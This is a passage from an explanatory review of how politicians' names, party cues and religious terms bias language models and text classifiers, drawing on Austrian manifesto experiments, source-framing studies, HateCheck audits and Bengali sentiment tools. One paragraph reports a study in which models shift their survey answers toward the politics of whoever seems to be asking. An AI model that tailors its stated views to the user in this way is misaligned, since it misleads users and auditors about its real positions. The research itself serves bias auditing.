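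Exchanging targets makes this problem worse because it can change a sentence's correct label. One sentence in the data calls Black Lives Matter a religious cult that opposes Christianity. The exchanged version calls Christianity a religious cult that opposes Black Lives Matter, which would plausibly move the sentence from right to left. Exchanging the first target lowered Llama-8B's accuracy on political leaning from 54% to 46%. If the exchanged sentences are still scored against the original labels, some of that eight-point drop comes from correct answers counted as errors. Replacing the first target with a pronoun lowered accuracy to 49%, which suggests that the names had been helping the model.

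### Models released in 2026

A short literature search in early December 2026 found no repeat of these name swaps on models released that year, though one may exist. The closest recent work, *Evaluating Cultural Reasoning and Robustness in LLMs for Spanish Political Discourse* (2026), keeps the politician the same, uses language models to reverse the sentiment of political posts, and checks whether the predicted label reverses too. A model could pass this test and still rate one party's politicians lower than another's in identical sentences, so anyone who uses a 2026 model for political text would need to run the name swap on that model, with the prompt they intend to use.

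## What happens when a statement is attributed to a party

In the name swaps described so far, the politician was the target of the sentence. A party cue instead tells the reader who is speaking. The sentence "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy" doesn't praise or criticise the Greens, but a reader who knows the party may use that knowledge to decide what "modern" means.

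### Ten coders and four Austrian parties

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested how much people rely on such knowledge. They took 200 statements on immigration and integration from Austrian election manifestos of 1986 to 2013 and removed every mention of the party. For each of ten coders, they then randomly attributed each statement to the Greens, the centre-left Social Democrats (SPÖ), the centre-right People's Party (ÖVP), the far-right Freedom Party (FPÖ), or no party. Each coder read all 200 statements and labelled their stance on immigration as positive, negative, or neutral or unclear. Because the attribution was random, statements attributed to the Greens could not be coded as more positive simply because the Greens had written friendlier ones.

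The coders judged statements more positively when they were attributed to the Greens and more negatively when they were attributed to the FPÖ. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's abstract gives the FPÖ result the other way round, but the coefficients in their appendix show a shift toward negative. Attribution to the Greens raised the chance of a positive label by 22 percentage points and lowered the chance of a neutral label by 19 points and of a negative label by 3.

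The SPÖ and ÖVP cues had no detectable effect, though they may still have influenced the coders. The estimate for the SPÖ was almost exactly zero, but its 95% interval was wide enough to include an effect about two fifths the size of the one for the Greens.

Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer suggest that coders rely on the party when a statement is ambiguous. The large drop in neutral labels fits this idea, but a more direct test in their appendix gives it little support. They grouped the statements as clearly negative, ambiguous or clearly positive, and found no significant difference in how strongly the cues affected each group.

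### The same statements, read by language models

Vallejo Vera and Driggers gave the 200 statements to GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o, Llama 3-70B and Llama 3.1-70B. Each model labelled every statement five times, once with each party and once with none. Unlike a person, a language model can judge the same statement afresh each time if each prompt starts a new conversation. Vallejo Vera and Driggers ran the whole test ten times at temperature zero and kept the label each model gave most often.

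The table shows how many percentage points each cue added to or subtracted from each label's share, compared with the same statements with no party named.

| Party cue | Positive | Neutral or unclear | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | +13.9 | −3.0 | −10.9 |
| SPÖ | +6.7 | −1.0 | −5.6 |
| FPÖ | −15.9 | −1.3 | +17.2 |

According to the regression behind these figures, the models label about 42% of the statements positive when no party is named and about 56% when the statements are attributed to the Greens. Attributing them to the FPÖ raises the share of negative labels from about 33% to 50%. Attributing them to the ÖVP moves labels toward negative by only about 2 points. That shift is not significant in this regression, but it is in one that accounts for differences between statements.

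Many statements moved into or out of the neutral category, but the neutral column shows only small changes because these moves largely offset each other. With the SPÖ cue, GPT-4o changed 18% of its neutral labels to positive and none to negative. Human coders changed similar shares in each direction, as you would expect from ordinary disagreement between people if the cue had no effect. The Llama models, and to a lesser degree OpenAI's, were also more likely than people to change neutral labels to positive for the Greens and to negative for the FPÖ. OpenAI's models more often changed positive labels to neutral when the FPÖ was the speaker. This is more worrying because a positive label suggests that the wording already gave some evidence of the stance.

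When a statement already seemed negative without a party, all four models labeled it negative almost every time with the FPÖ cue added, while people did so 80% of the time. Part of this difference comes from the study design. Each person saw a statement only once, so comparing two cues for the same statement means comparing different people, who may disagree regardless of the cue. Each language model answered with both cues, so its answers are compared with each other.

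The party cues also affected how well the models agreed with human coders. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement between coders, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Between GPT-4o and the human coders, alpha was 0.68 on statements attributed to the Social Democrats (SPÖ) but only 0.37 on those attributed to the Freedom Party (FPÖ). A researcher who validated GPT-4o only on SPÖ statements would therefore overestimate how well it agrees with human coders on FPÖ statements.

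### Comparing people with models

Comparing regression coefficients gives contradictory answers about whether models rely on party cues more than people do. The coefficient for the Greens is about 1 for people. For the language models it is 0.56 in one regression and 2.37 in another, although both regressions use the same labels. The models therefore look about half as sensitive as people in the first regression and more than twice as sensitive in the second.

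An ordered logistic regression places every statement on a hidden scale from anti-immigration to pro-immigration, with two cut points that divide the scale into negative, neutral and positive. A party cue moves the statement along the scale, and random variation also moves it in either direction. The scale has no natural unit, so the regression sets one by giving the random variation a fixed size. The coefficient for a party cue therefore measures the shift relative to the variation that the regression leaves unexplained.

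The regression that gave 0.56 treats the differences between the 200 statements as unexplained variation. The one that gave 2.37 estimates a separate term for each statement, which leaves much less variation unexplained, so the same shift produces a coefficient about four times as large. The human regressions also include statement terms, but this does not make their coefficients fully comparable with the models'. If ten people disagree more than four models do, their unexplained variation is larger, and the same change in their labels will produce a smaller coefficient.

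Predicted probabilities are easier to compare because their unit, labels per hundred statements, means the same for everyone, but it still matters which statements they describe. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (Vallejo Vera and Driggers, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that the Greens cue raises the models' chance of a positive label by 45.6 points when the regression includes statement terms. The 13.9 points in the table come from a regression without those terms.

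Both figures are correct. The 13.9 points are an average over the whole collection, including many statements so clear that no cue would change their label. The 45.6 points apply to a statement in the middle of the hidden scale. According to the regression's cut points, such a statement has a 77% chance of a neutral label when no party is given. The human figure of 22 points also comes from a regression with statement terms, so 45.6 is the fairer figure to compare it with. The comparison suggests that the models rely on the Greens cue roughly twice as much as people do when a statement is unclear. The ratio is rough because a statement in the middle for the models may not be in the middle for people.

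Vallejo Vera and Driggers also combined the human and model data in one regression to estimate the probability of each label. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were 26.8 and 24.9 percentage points more likely than people to label a statement negative when it was attributed to the FPÖ. But OpenAI's models also gave more negative labels than people when no party was named, so the party cue explains only part of these gaps. To isolate its effect, one would subtract each coder's share of negative labels without a party from its share with the FPÖ cue and compare the differences.

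### Statements on less divisive subjects

Vallejo Vera and Driggers tested whether naming the FPÖ lowers the models' labels whatever the subject, as a general bias against the party would. They used 200 statements drawn at random from a collection of Austrian parliamentary debates and press releases from 1995 to 2013. Most concerned less divisive issues, on which a reader would not know in advance where each party stood.

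This time it made no systematic difference which party a statement was attributed to. But when a statement was attributed to any party, GPT-3.5 Turbo gave more negative labels and GPT-4o gave fewer.

The result suggests that party cues influence the models more as information about the party's position on the issue than through a general bias against the party. The evidence is inconclusive because 200 statements may be too few to detect a small difference between parties, and GPT-4o gave so few positive labels that the researchers had to analyse it separately using only negative and neutral ones. The result is compatible with Elbouanani and colleagues' finding of lower sentiment toward far-right politicians across many news sentences. Those politicians were the targets of the sentences, so a bad reputation could affect the label directly, whereas here the party is the speaker and its reputation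 matters only if it helps to interpret the words.

A good result on mixed topics is weak evidence that such a classifier will work well on immigration. A test has to use the subject the classifier will be applied to, especially if the parties are known to disagree about it.

Accuracy on ordinary political texts is a poor substitute for testing the same statement with different speakers. *Examining the Influence of Political Bias on Large Language Model Performance* (Ng, Cruickshank and Lee, 2025) compared seven language models on three stance datasets, using four ways of writing the prompt. Accuracy differed significantly between political tasks, but the differences were mainly between datasets, and the models and prompts performed similarly. A classifier may therefore do worse on one party's statements because they come from a harder dataset, and the only way to rule that out is to change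 the speaker and keep the statement the same. Accuracy was also lower when it was less clear whom or what a statement was directed at. Naming a party may affect predictions most in such texts, but the study did not test this.

### Agreeing with a statement and labelling it correctly

Several experiments that change the speaker instead measure how far a model agrees with the statement. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral write 4,800 short statements on 24 controversial topics. Each model then rated its agreement with every statement under ten conditions, which produced 192,000 ratings. Each statement appeared either without an author or attributed to an unspecified person, a person from China, France or the United States, or one of various language models.

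When no author was given, average agreement was above 90% for every pairing of a rating model with a writing model. When the author was "a person from China", DeepSeek's agreement fell by about 6 points overall and by about 24 points on international politics. Grok 2's agreement fell by 14 points on international politics and o3-mini's by less than 3, while Mistral's drop of 4.5 points was not significant.

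One example shows what may have caused the largest drops. DeepSeek's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% when the author was "a person" to 0% when the author was "a person from China". It explained that a Chinese person would be expected to support the One-China principle, under which Taiwan is part of China. Germani and Spitale call the overall pattern an anti-Chinese bias. But on the war in Gaza, DeepSeek agreed slightly more with statements from a Chinese author than with anonymous ones, which is not what we would expect from a general bias against Chinese people.

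*Epistemic Constitutionalism* (Loi, 2026) offers a narrower explanation, in which the models react to a mismatch between the speaker and the position. In a preregistered test, Loi asked newer models to rate the strength of arguments on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6 Sol rated a national-security argument about AI policy 0.64 when it was attributed to College Republicans and 0.36 when it was attributed to the anti-war group CODEPINK. It rated a civil-rights argument almost the same for both groups (0.72 and 0.74). A fixed preference for one group would have produced a similar gap on both arguments. The test doesn't prove that the mismatch is the cause, since the groups also differ in expertise and fame.

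*Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (Yeste, Greco and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for Spain. The experiment used 1,075 posts by the leaders of the country's three main parties and presented each post anonymously and under each leader's name. The model gpt-oss-20b played 791 invented people with different values and decided whether each would support or reject the post. On a scale from −1 to 1, support was lower than for the anonymous version by 0.10 under the name of the Socialist Pedro Sánchez or the conservative Alberto Núñez Feijóo, and by 0.19 under that of the radical-right Santiago Abascal. The drop was smallest when the post carried its real author's name (0.07 to 0.09) and largest when the named leader was very unlikely to have written it (0.15 to 0.23). These groups contain different posts, so the comparison is only suggestive.

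These results don't show that the models would mislabel the statements. The Taiwan statement supports independence whoever wrote it, and a model could give it 0% agreement and still label its stance correctly. But a model could also confuse the two judgements. It may label a statement welcoming refugees as neutral, for example, because the statement seems insincere coming from an FPÖ politician. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, which summarises the work of Germani and Spitale, recommends running an evaluation both with and without the source. For a stance classifier, this would show which labels depend on the source, but not which label is right when the two differ.

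In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) collected 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, half from ruling blocs and half from the opposition. They used seven prompts for each post, each instructing the model to identify the post's stance first and then, separately, to give its own response to it. They counted the model's position only if its answers were reasonably consistent.

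GPT-5.6 Luna supported 4% of the posts from Russia's ruling party and opposed 17%, while it supported 42% of the posts from the Russian opposition and opposed 2%. Most models also preferred posts by Democrats to posts by Republicans in the United States. Osman and colleagues did not put one side's name on the other side's posts, so these differences in agreement may come entirely from what the posts say. A researcher counting posts that defend the war in Ukraine need not worry that a model opposes them, as long as it recognises what they are.

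Osman and colleagues did not score the first answers against human labels, so their figures can't show whether the models recognised the posts' stances equally well for both sides. They examined 90 responses from cases where the model's own position had varied between prompts. In 10 of them, the model had responded to a side issue instead of the main claim, and in 7 it had judged a person or group instead of the proposed action. Both rates are probably lower in general, because the sample included only cases where the model had been inconsistent. To test whether disagreement affects labelling, researchers could have people label the posts and compare the model's errors on posts it supports with its errors on equally difficult posts it opposes.

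Such percentages also make a model's own position look more stable than it is. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel (2026) asked six models survey questions on partisan issues. The models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77% of the questions. When the person asking claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43%. An agreement score therefore depends partly on who seems to be asking, which is another reason not to use it to predict labelling errors.

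### When using the party is sound

Vallejo Vera and Driggers point out that party cues can help if what the model has learned about the party is correct, and Loi extends this point to sources in general. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing who wrote it, but much political language consists of claims that readers can't check, so they have good reason to ask who is making a claim and why.

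This argument is right, but it justifies only a limited use of the cue. Suppose people who read a party's ambiguous statements on immigration in context judge four in five of them to be negative. For a new ambiguous statement, the cue should raise the probability of a negative label from 50% to 80%, and a classifier that goes to 99% gives the cue too much weight. Now suppose the wording is clear, and twenty times as common in positive statements as in negative ones. The odds in favour of positive are then 20 to 1 before the cue and 5 to 1 after it. The probability of a positive label falls from 95% to 83%, but the label should stay the same.

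The Austrian experiments can't show whether the models stay within such limits. At most one of the four parties paired with each statement was its real author, so even a sensible use of the cue would often have led to the wrong answer. Random cues measure how much a party's name influences the models. To find out whether that influence is justified, a researcher would need to know each statement's real author and have a reliable reading of its intended meaning, for example from experts who had read the surrounding pages of the manifesto. If a classifier is more accurate on ambiguous statements when given the real party's name, and its probabilities match how often that party's statements turn out to be positive or negative, it is making a sound inference.

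Statements that depart from a party's reputation would be especially informative, and the Austrian manifestos contain some. The FPÖ wrote that it wanted foreigners already living in Austria to integrate successfully. The ÖVP wanted volunteer fire brigades to accept people from migrant backgrounds. The Greens proposed choosing immigrants partly by their education, language skills and work experience. Even a good reader will sometimes misjudge such a statement when it is ambiguous, because they will interpret it using the party's usual position. But a classifier that also misjudges clear statements, such as the one about fire brigades, is stereotyping the party, because it gives the party's reputation more weight than the words.

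The model's knowledge of the parties also matters. *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026) tested seven language models on the positions of eight parties on ten issues, and found that the models could put the parties in order but could not identify each one's position. The order is enough to infer that an ambiguous sentence is more likely to be hostile if it comes from the FPÖ than from the Greens, but the calculation above requires knowing how much more likely.

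A model's accurate knowledge of politics can go out of date. Yeste and colleagues compared their invented people with monthly Spanish opinion polls. The model's ranking of the three leaders matched that of right-wing respondents in every poll from April 2022 to December 2024, but in only 4 of the 20 polls since then. The model, whose training data ends in June 2024, missed a later shift toward Abascal. These polls measure popularity, but knowledge of policy can go out of date in the same way. If a party changes its position on immigration after a model's training ends, the model will interpret the party's new statements based on the old position.

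## How religious and community terms shift predictions

Many hostility classifiers raise their score when a sentence names a religious community, even if it only says that someone lives with two Muslims. Such a name is rarely evidence of hostility, whereas a party's name can be evidence of what a speaker means. Sentiment classifiers' scores also shift with the community named, and which community scores higher varies between classifiers.

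### Why a harmless mention can look hostile

Hateful posts often name the communities they attack, while harmless posts can be about anything, and few mention Muslims or Jews. A classifier trained on both can therefore learn to treat a community's name as a sign of hate. *Fair Hate Speech Detection through Evaluation of Social Group Counterfactuals* (Mostafazadeh Davani, Omrani and colleagues, 2020) gives "Muslim" as an example of a word that is frequent in hateful training posts, and links this to the higher rate at which classifiers wrongly flag posts containing it.

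The way researchers collect posts can make this worse. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, cite a hate speech dataset in which 90% of the racist tweets came from a single author. A classifier trained on it may learn that author's favourite targets instead of what racist posts have in common.

A classifier can score two faiths differently even if both names are more common in harmless comments than in hateful ones. In the training data of the PwC classifier, Singh and colleagues found references to Islam in 0.10% of hateful comments and 0.15% of harmless ones. For Christianity, the figures were 0.07% and 0.24%. A classifier that only counted words would treat both names as signs of a harmless comment, but Christianity would be the stronger sign (3.4 to 1, against 1.5 to 1). The same comment would get a higher hate score if it named Islam instead of Christianity.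 The PwC classifier did favour Christianity, but only by 0.0067 on a measure in which opposite errors cancel out.

False positives are often comments by members of the named community, who have the most reason to mention it. They announce a festival meal, ask how to fast during exams, or describe abuse they have received. Suppose a news site receives 1,000 comments that name one faith, 900 of them harmless and 100 hostile. A classifier that catches 80% of the hostile comments and wrongly flags 15% of the harmless ones will flag 80 hostile comments and 135 harmless ones, so almost two thirds of the flagged comments are harmless. On a test set with equal numbers of hostile and harmless comments, the same error rates would make only 16% of the flagged comments harmless. A developer who relies only on that test set will greatly underestimate the share of the site's flagged comments that are harmless.

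Swapping group names can still rightly change the label when a sentence relies on a stereotype about one group. To estimate how common such sentences are, Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues used GPT-2 to compare the probability of 2 million posts from the social network Gab, each naming one group, with that of versions naming 64 other groups. The original group was the most probable in 2.9% of posts, against about 1.5% by chance, and ranked in the top tenth in 13.9%, against 10% by chance. So most posts contained little that pointed to one particular group. The estimate is rough because GPT-2 also assigns higher probabilities to common words, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

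### Necessity and sufficiency in one sentence

A classifier that flags "These Muslims disgust me so much" as hateful is correct, but it may be correct for a bad reason. Balkır and colleagues used this sentence to show what their necessity and sufficiency scores reveal about a classifier trained on tweets.

The program blanks out random groups of words and fills the gaps using a language model trained only on harmless text. The classifier then labels each altered sentence. A word's necessity is roughly the share of sentences that lose the hateful label when that word changes, and its sufficiency is roughly the share that keep the label when only other words change. The program makes about 100 altered sentences for each word. For necessity, it gives more weight to sentences with few changed words, and for sufficiency, to sentences with few original words left.

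The table gives the scores for this sentence and for the same sentence about women.

| Word | Necessity, "Muslims" | Sufficiency, "Muslims" | Necessity, "women" | Sufficiency, "women" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| These | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.21 |
| Muslims / women | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| disgust | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.37 |
| me | 0.00 | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| so | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.11 |
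| much | 0.01 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.03 |

The scores for "women" are close to what a hate speech classifier should produce. Changing either "women" or "disgust" nearly always removes the hateful label, and keeping "women" while changing the other words seldom preserves it. In the sentence about Muslims, changing "disgust" removes the label only about 20% of the time, and keeping "Muslims" while changing the other words nearly always preserves it. Even "so" has a sufficiency of 0.30 in that sentence, probably because many of the variants that kept "so" also kept "Muslims".

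These scores come from hateful sentences, but they predict errors on harmless ones. Balkır and colleagues trained six classifiers on three datasets and tested them on neutral and positive statements from HateCheck, about 45 for each group. Three of the six each flagged 78% of the statements about Muslims and 2% of those about women. In these three, the average sufficiency of the group's name was 0.74 to 0.82 for Muslims and 0.21 to 0.34 for women. The identical error rates are a strange coincidence, but two of the other classifiers also flagged statements about Muslims far more often than those about women (82% against 36%, and 96% against 42%). The sixth had about the same sufficiency for both names and flagged 22% of the statements about Muslims and 31% of those about women.

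Low necessity predicts a different error. If changing the target rarely removes the label, the classifier is reacting to the abusive words regardless of their target. The classifier with the lowest necessity scores flagged 37% of sentences expressing disgust at objects, such as "I really can't stand cauliflower." Balkır and colleagues computed both scores only for hateful sentences that the classifier had already flagged, so neither score can reveal hate speech that a classifier misses.

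### Praise that raises the score and abuse that goes unnoticed

A classifier can overreact to one community and overlook hostility to another. Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, found both problems in a public toxicity classifier. Its developer had trained it on more than 1.8 million comments, using a method meant to reduce false alarms about identity groups.

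Nejadgholi and colleagues built sentences such as "Muslims are [adjective]" using 100 adjectives for each of five sentiment levels, from very negative to very positive. For each level, they averaged the classifier's internal representations of the sentences, shifted the representations of 1,000 random tweets very slightly toward that average, and counted how many tweets got a higher toxicity score.

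In the sentence "They are [adjective]", negative adjectives raised the classifier's scores and positive ones did not, which is the correct behavior. When "They" was replaced by "Muslims", "Black people" or "gay people", positive adjectives raised the scores too. With "disabled people", even very negative adjectives had no consistent effect. The classifier also scores threats separately, and negative adjectives raised that score only when the sentence was about Muslims.

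This method measures how consistently a score rises, not by how much, so a tweet whose score went from 0.010 to 0.011 would count as a rise. It also covers only one sentence pattern. The result is good evidence that the classifier weighs the same adjective differently for different groups, but it does not estimate how many comments a site would wrongly remove or leave up.

A classifier that depends on names will also miss abuse that avoids them. Hartmann and colleagues sent more than five million queries to moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Jigsaw. The services often relied on group names to predict hate speech. All five flagged too much content related to Jewish and Muslim people, among other groups, and too much speech that counters hate. They also missed too much hate speech that used coded language instead of a group's name. OpenAI's and Amazon's services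 did slightly better than the rest. The study tested OpenAI's August 2023 version, so the findings may not hold for its current service.

Gaps in the training data can have a similar effect. *HateBench* (2025) found that detectors performed unevenly across identity groups, including religious ones. It notes that a detector may, for instance, do badly on hate speech about refugees if its training set contains no examples of it.

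### Four language models in 2026

Wang and Song (2026) tested these two failures in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*. In September 2026 they gave 421 sentence patterns from HateCheck to four prompted language models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash). They filled each pattern with the name of each of seven groups in turn, of which Muslims were the only religious group. In 325 patterns the sentence is hateful whichever group it names, and in the other 96 it is harmless. Wang and Song then calculated each group's error rate minus the average rate for the other six groups on the same patterns.

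All four models averaged at least 95% accuracy on hateful and harmless text. None missed clearly more hateful sentences about Muslims than about the other groups. Differences in false alarms between groups mostly disappeared when every group appeared in the same patterns. On the full test set, for example, GLM flagged 10.4% of the harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% for any other group. Most of those errors came from reclaimed slurs (slurs that members of a group use about themselves), which the test set includes only for some groups. On the shared patterns, the excess fell to 3.6 points. Wang and Song attribute the remainder to reclaimed slurs too, but the shared patterns contain none, so a small real gap may remain.

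The clearest failure was in detecting hate against women. Hy4's miss rate was 8.3 points higher for women than for the other groups, and DeepSeek's was 4.4 points higher. Both models missed "I have so much disdain for these women" but flagged the same sentence about trans people. Their explanations described the first as personal dislike or disdain and the second as an attack on a protected group. Adding a definition that lists sex as a protected characteristic lowered Hy4's gap only to 6.7 points, a change that could be due to chance.

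This is a much better result for Muslims than the older classifiers produced, but it does not show that the problem is solved. With 96 harmless patterns, the test could easily miss a gap of two or three points. HateCheck has been public for years, so its sentences may have been in the models' training data. The sentences are also short and plain, and Jews, Hindus and Sikhs do not appear in them. Hartmann and colleagues tested different systems on different text, so the contrast with their findings does not by itself show that moderation has improved. To test that, an auditor would need to run both kinds of system on the same harmless posts by believers.

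### Thirteen public tools for Bengali

Hate speech detectors usually err by giving higher hostility scores to text that mentions a minority people often attack. Sentiment classifiers show no such consistent pattern. Das, Guha and colleagues (2024), in *The “Colonial Impulse” of Natural Language Processing*, audited tools that score the sentiment of Bengali, a language whose speakers are mostly Muslim or Hindu. In November 2022 they found 33 candidates on two code-sharing sites. Thirteen either worked or came with enough code and data to rebuild, and the researchers put all of these tools' scores on a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive).

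The researchers audited the tools with the Bengali test set that Das and colleagues published in 2023. Some of its sentences come in pairs that explicitly name Hindus or Muslims, while others imply religion through typical names and words for relatives. The implicit sentences are not paired, so the researchers drew equal numbers of Hindu and Muslim ones and compared their average scores. Because the explicit pairs far outnumber these averages, the results mostly reflect direct mentions of the two communities. The audit could therefore miss a tool that treats "Hindu" and "Muslim" alike but scores Hindu and Muslim first names differently.

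A tool counted as biased if it showed a significant difference in at least eight of ten separate parts of the data. By this rule, four tools (about 30%) gave higher scores to Hindu identities and five (38%) to Muslim ones. The other four did not consistently score either group higher.

Single sentences are a poor guide to a classifier's overall bias. Over the whole test set, a tool the researchers call T1 scored Muslim identities lower. But it scored a sentence meaning "I talked to elder sister yesterday" at 0.99 with the Muslim word *apa* and 0.00003 with the Hindu word *didi*, which on its own would suggest that T1 strongly favours Muslims.

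Das and colleagues also tested whether explicit mentions score differently from implicit ones, but only for nationality. The tools scored sentences that named Bangladeshis or Indians more negatively than sentences that only used each country's vocabulary. The sentences covered unrelated subjects, such as a romantic comedy and freezing water, which may explain the difference. To isolate the effect of explicit mention, a researcher could write pairs of sentences that differ only in whether they call a person a Hindu or give that person a typically Hindu name.

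### Who built the tools

Das and colleagues found no significant relationship between the religion of a tool's developers and the religious identity the tool favoured (p = 0.15). The developers of seven tools told the researchers their religion. Hindus had built two, both of which favoured Hindu identities. Muslims had built the other five, of which two favoured Muslim identities, one favoured Hindu identities and two favoured neither.

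Seven tools are too few to detect a link between developers' religion and their tools' bias. Three of the seven favoured Hindus, including both tools built by Hindu developers. This is the strongest pattern two tools can produce, but it could easily be chance. If religion were unrelated to bias, both Hindu-built tools would still be among those three in 3 of 21 possible arrangements, or 14% of the time.

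### The same data in two language models

Three of the same researchers, Das, Guha and Semaan, separated the influence of the training data from that of the underlying language model in *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025). They collected 19 Bengali sentiment datasets with an average of 16,415 labelled examples, and used each one to fine-tune, or further train, two existing models. mBERT had learned from text in 104 languages, and BanglaBERT had learned from Bengali text. They then tested the resulting 38 classifiers on the same sentences as before.

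Nine of the 38 (24%) gave consistently higher scores to Hindu identities and 23 (61%) to Muslim ones. The table compares these results with the earlier audit.

| Classifiers | Number | Favoured Hindu identities | Favoured Muslim identities | No consistent preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public tools, 2024 audit | 13 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Fine-tuned mBERT, 2025 audit | 19 | 7 | 11 | 1 |
| Fine-tuned BanglaBERT, 2025 audit | 19 | 2 | 12 | 5 |

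The fine-tuned versions of mBERT and BanglaBERT agreed for nine datasets, favouring Muslims in eight and Hindus in one. For four datasets, they favoured opposite communities despite identical training examples. For the remaining six, at least one version had no consistent preference. The labelled examples therefore affect the direction of the bias but do not determine it alone. A team that switched from mBERT to BanglaBERT and kept its data could reverse the bias without noticing.

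The 38 classifiers are not independent, since each dataset appears twice and every classifier starts from one of two models. The lead for Muslim identities holds among these classifiers, but it is a weak basis for predicting how another would behave. The percentages reflect only the direction of each difference, not its size, so some differences may be very small.

Das and colleagues found that religion made a consistent difference to the scores of 32 of the 38 classifiers, but to the "positive" and "negative" labels of only 12. They recommend scores as the more sensitive test. Part of the gap may be statistical, because the test for labels did not account for the sentences being paired. Still, someone who only counts positive and negative posts will probably see less bias than someone who averages scores.

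The developers of 12 datasets answered questions about themselves. Muslims had made 11 of them, and a team with an agnostic member had made the twelfth. A test for a link between the developers' religion and the direction of bias gave a p-value of 0.27. The test compared 22 classifiers from the first 11 datasets with two from the twelfth, and no dataset was made by Hindus alone, so it could not show whether Hindu and Muslim developers produce different results. The table used for the test also lists three classifiers differently from the main results.

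In the main results, classifiers did not always favour their developers' own community, so knowing who built a classifier is no substitute for testing it. Of the 22 classifiers trained on datasets by Muslims, 12 favoured Muslim identities, six favoured Hindu ones and four favoured neither.

### When a faith is also a political signal

Several parties have a religion in their name, such as Germany's Christian Democratic Union and the Pakistan Muslim League. A classifier that gives "Muslim" a high hostility score may also give a high score to ordinary news about the League. An auditor can check for this by replacing the party's full name with its abbreviation. The overlap matters most under definitions of hate speech that protect religions but not parties. Under these definitions, calling Muslims parasites is hate speech, but calling members of the League parasites is not. A classifier has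 to use the whole phrase to distinguish the two, and one with a very high sufficiency for "Muslim" will wrongly label the insult to League members as hate speech.

A classifier can also make the opposite error and mistake hostility to a community for political opinion. Wang and Song found that Hy4 missed hateful sentences about immigrants more often than those about other groups, by 2.9 points. Its output described "Allowing any more immigrants into government will ruin our country" as legitimate commentary on immigration policy. When they added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists national origin but not immigration status, the gap rose to 6.7 points. Hy4 had no clear gap for Muslims, but the test sentences do not imitate party campaigns. Where a party campaigns against a religious minority, an auditor should include test sentences in the style of that party's speeches.

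"Jai Shri Ram" ("victory to Lord Ram") is both an expression of Hindu devotion and a slogan at Hindu nationalist rallies. If a classifier predicts the author's political leaning, the phrase can be good evidence in a political post but worthless in a post about a festival. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts from supporters of each of two parties, half about festivals and half about politics. The phrase occurs in 10 festival posts from each side, but in 50 political posts from the first party's supporters and 10 from the second's.

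Over all posts, supporters of the first party use the phrase 60 times and supporters of the second use it 20 times, so a classifier that counts words estimates a 75% chance that a post containing it comes from a supporter of the first party. The correct figure is 83% for political posts and 50% for festival posts. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier labels every devout supporter of the second party who uses the phrase in festival greetings as a supporter of the first. This problem affects any classifier that sorts Indian users by the party they support.

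Arabic religious expressions need the same care. Muslims say "Allahu akbar" in prayer and in celebration, but news reports often quote it in connection with attacks. A simple test is to score "Alhamdulillah, my exam went well" and "Thank God, my exam went well", which should receive the same sentiment and hostility scores. Testers should repeat the comparison in the languages users write in, because Hartmann and colleagues report that earlier tests, including some in Hindi and Arabic, often found moderation systems less accurate outside English.

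Words that indicate caste or region can also indicate party or religion. Some Indian parties draw much of their support from particular castes, so a classifier may associate a caste name with a party as well as a community. Das and colleagues describe how people came to associate the Bengali dialect of the east, now Bangladesh, with Muslims, lower-caste Hindus and refugees. In their 2025 audit, one classifier gave a sentence about the environment a score of 0.98 when the word for water was *pani* and 0.11 when it was *jol*. That gap could reflect nationality, religion or both. Their test set has no sentences specifically about caste, which they name as a subject for future audits.

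An auditor can separate the effects of religion and party by varying both in the same sentence. "[Name], a Harbour Party councillor, opened the library" needs four versions, pairing a typically Hindu or Muslim name with the Harbour or Meadow Party. Suppose the Muslim name lowers the sentiment score by 0.10 for the Harbour Party and 0.02 for the Meadow Party. The average drop is 0.06, but most of the effect is in the Harbour Party. Invented names work better than real politicians because, in many countries, most politicians of a given faith belong to a few parties. The auditor should still be careful with pairings that are rare in real life. Loi's experiment suggests that a model may react to a mismatch between a group and its usual position, and an unusual pairing of faith and party could have a similar effect.

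## Finding the source of the shift and reducing it

A name's effect on a classifier can come from four sources. The labelled examples may pair the name with one label. The annotators who supplied the labels may have judged the person instead of the text. The base model, the general language model that a developer adapts to the task, may have learned the person's reputation from its original training text. If the model is prompted, the instructions can also shift its predictions. The size of a shift is not enough to identify its source, and a remedy for one source can leave the others in place.

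### Names and labels that occur together

The simplest test is to count labels. For each name, the auditor calculates the share of positive and negative labels among the training examples that mention it, then checks whether the names with the highest share of negative labels also get the lowest scores. In the invented newspaper archive, where 40 of the 50 Harbour Party sentences were negative, the count would reveal the imbalance immediately. For stronger evidence, the auditor removes sentences until both parties have the same mix of labels, retrains the classifier and measures how much of the gap in scores remains.

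Plisiecki and colleagues found that the average rating of the posts about each politician explained 17.5% of the variance in their Polish model's scores for names alone, while party explained 48.5%. But the averages came from so few posts that they are too noisy to rule out co-occurrence as the cause.

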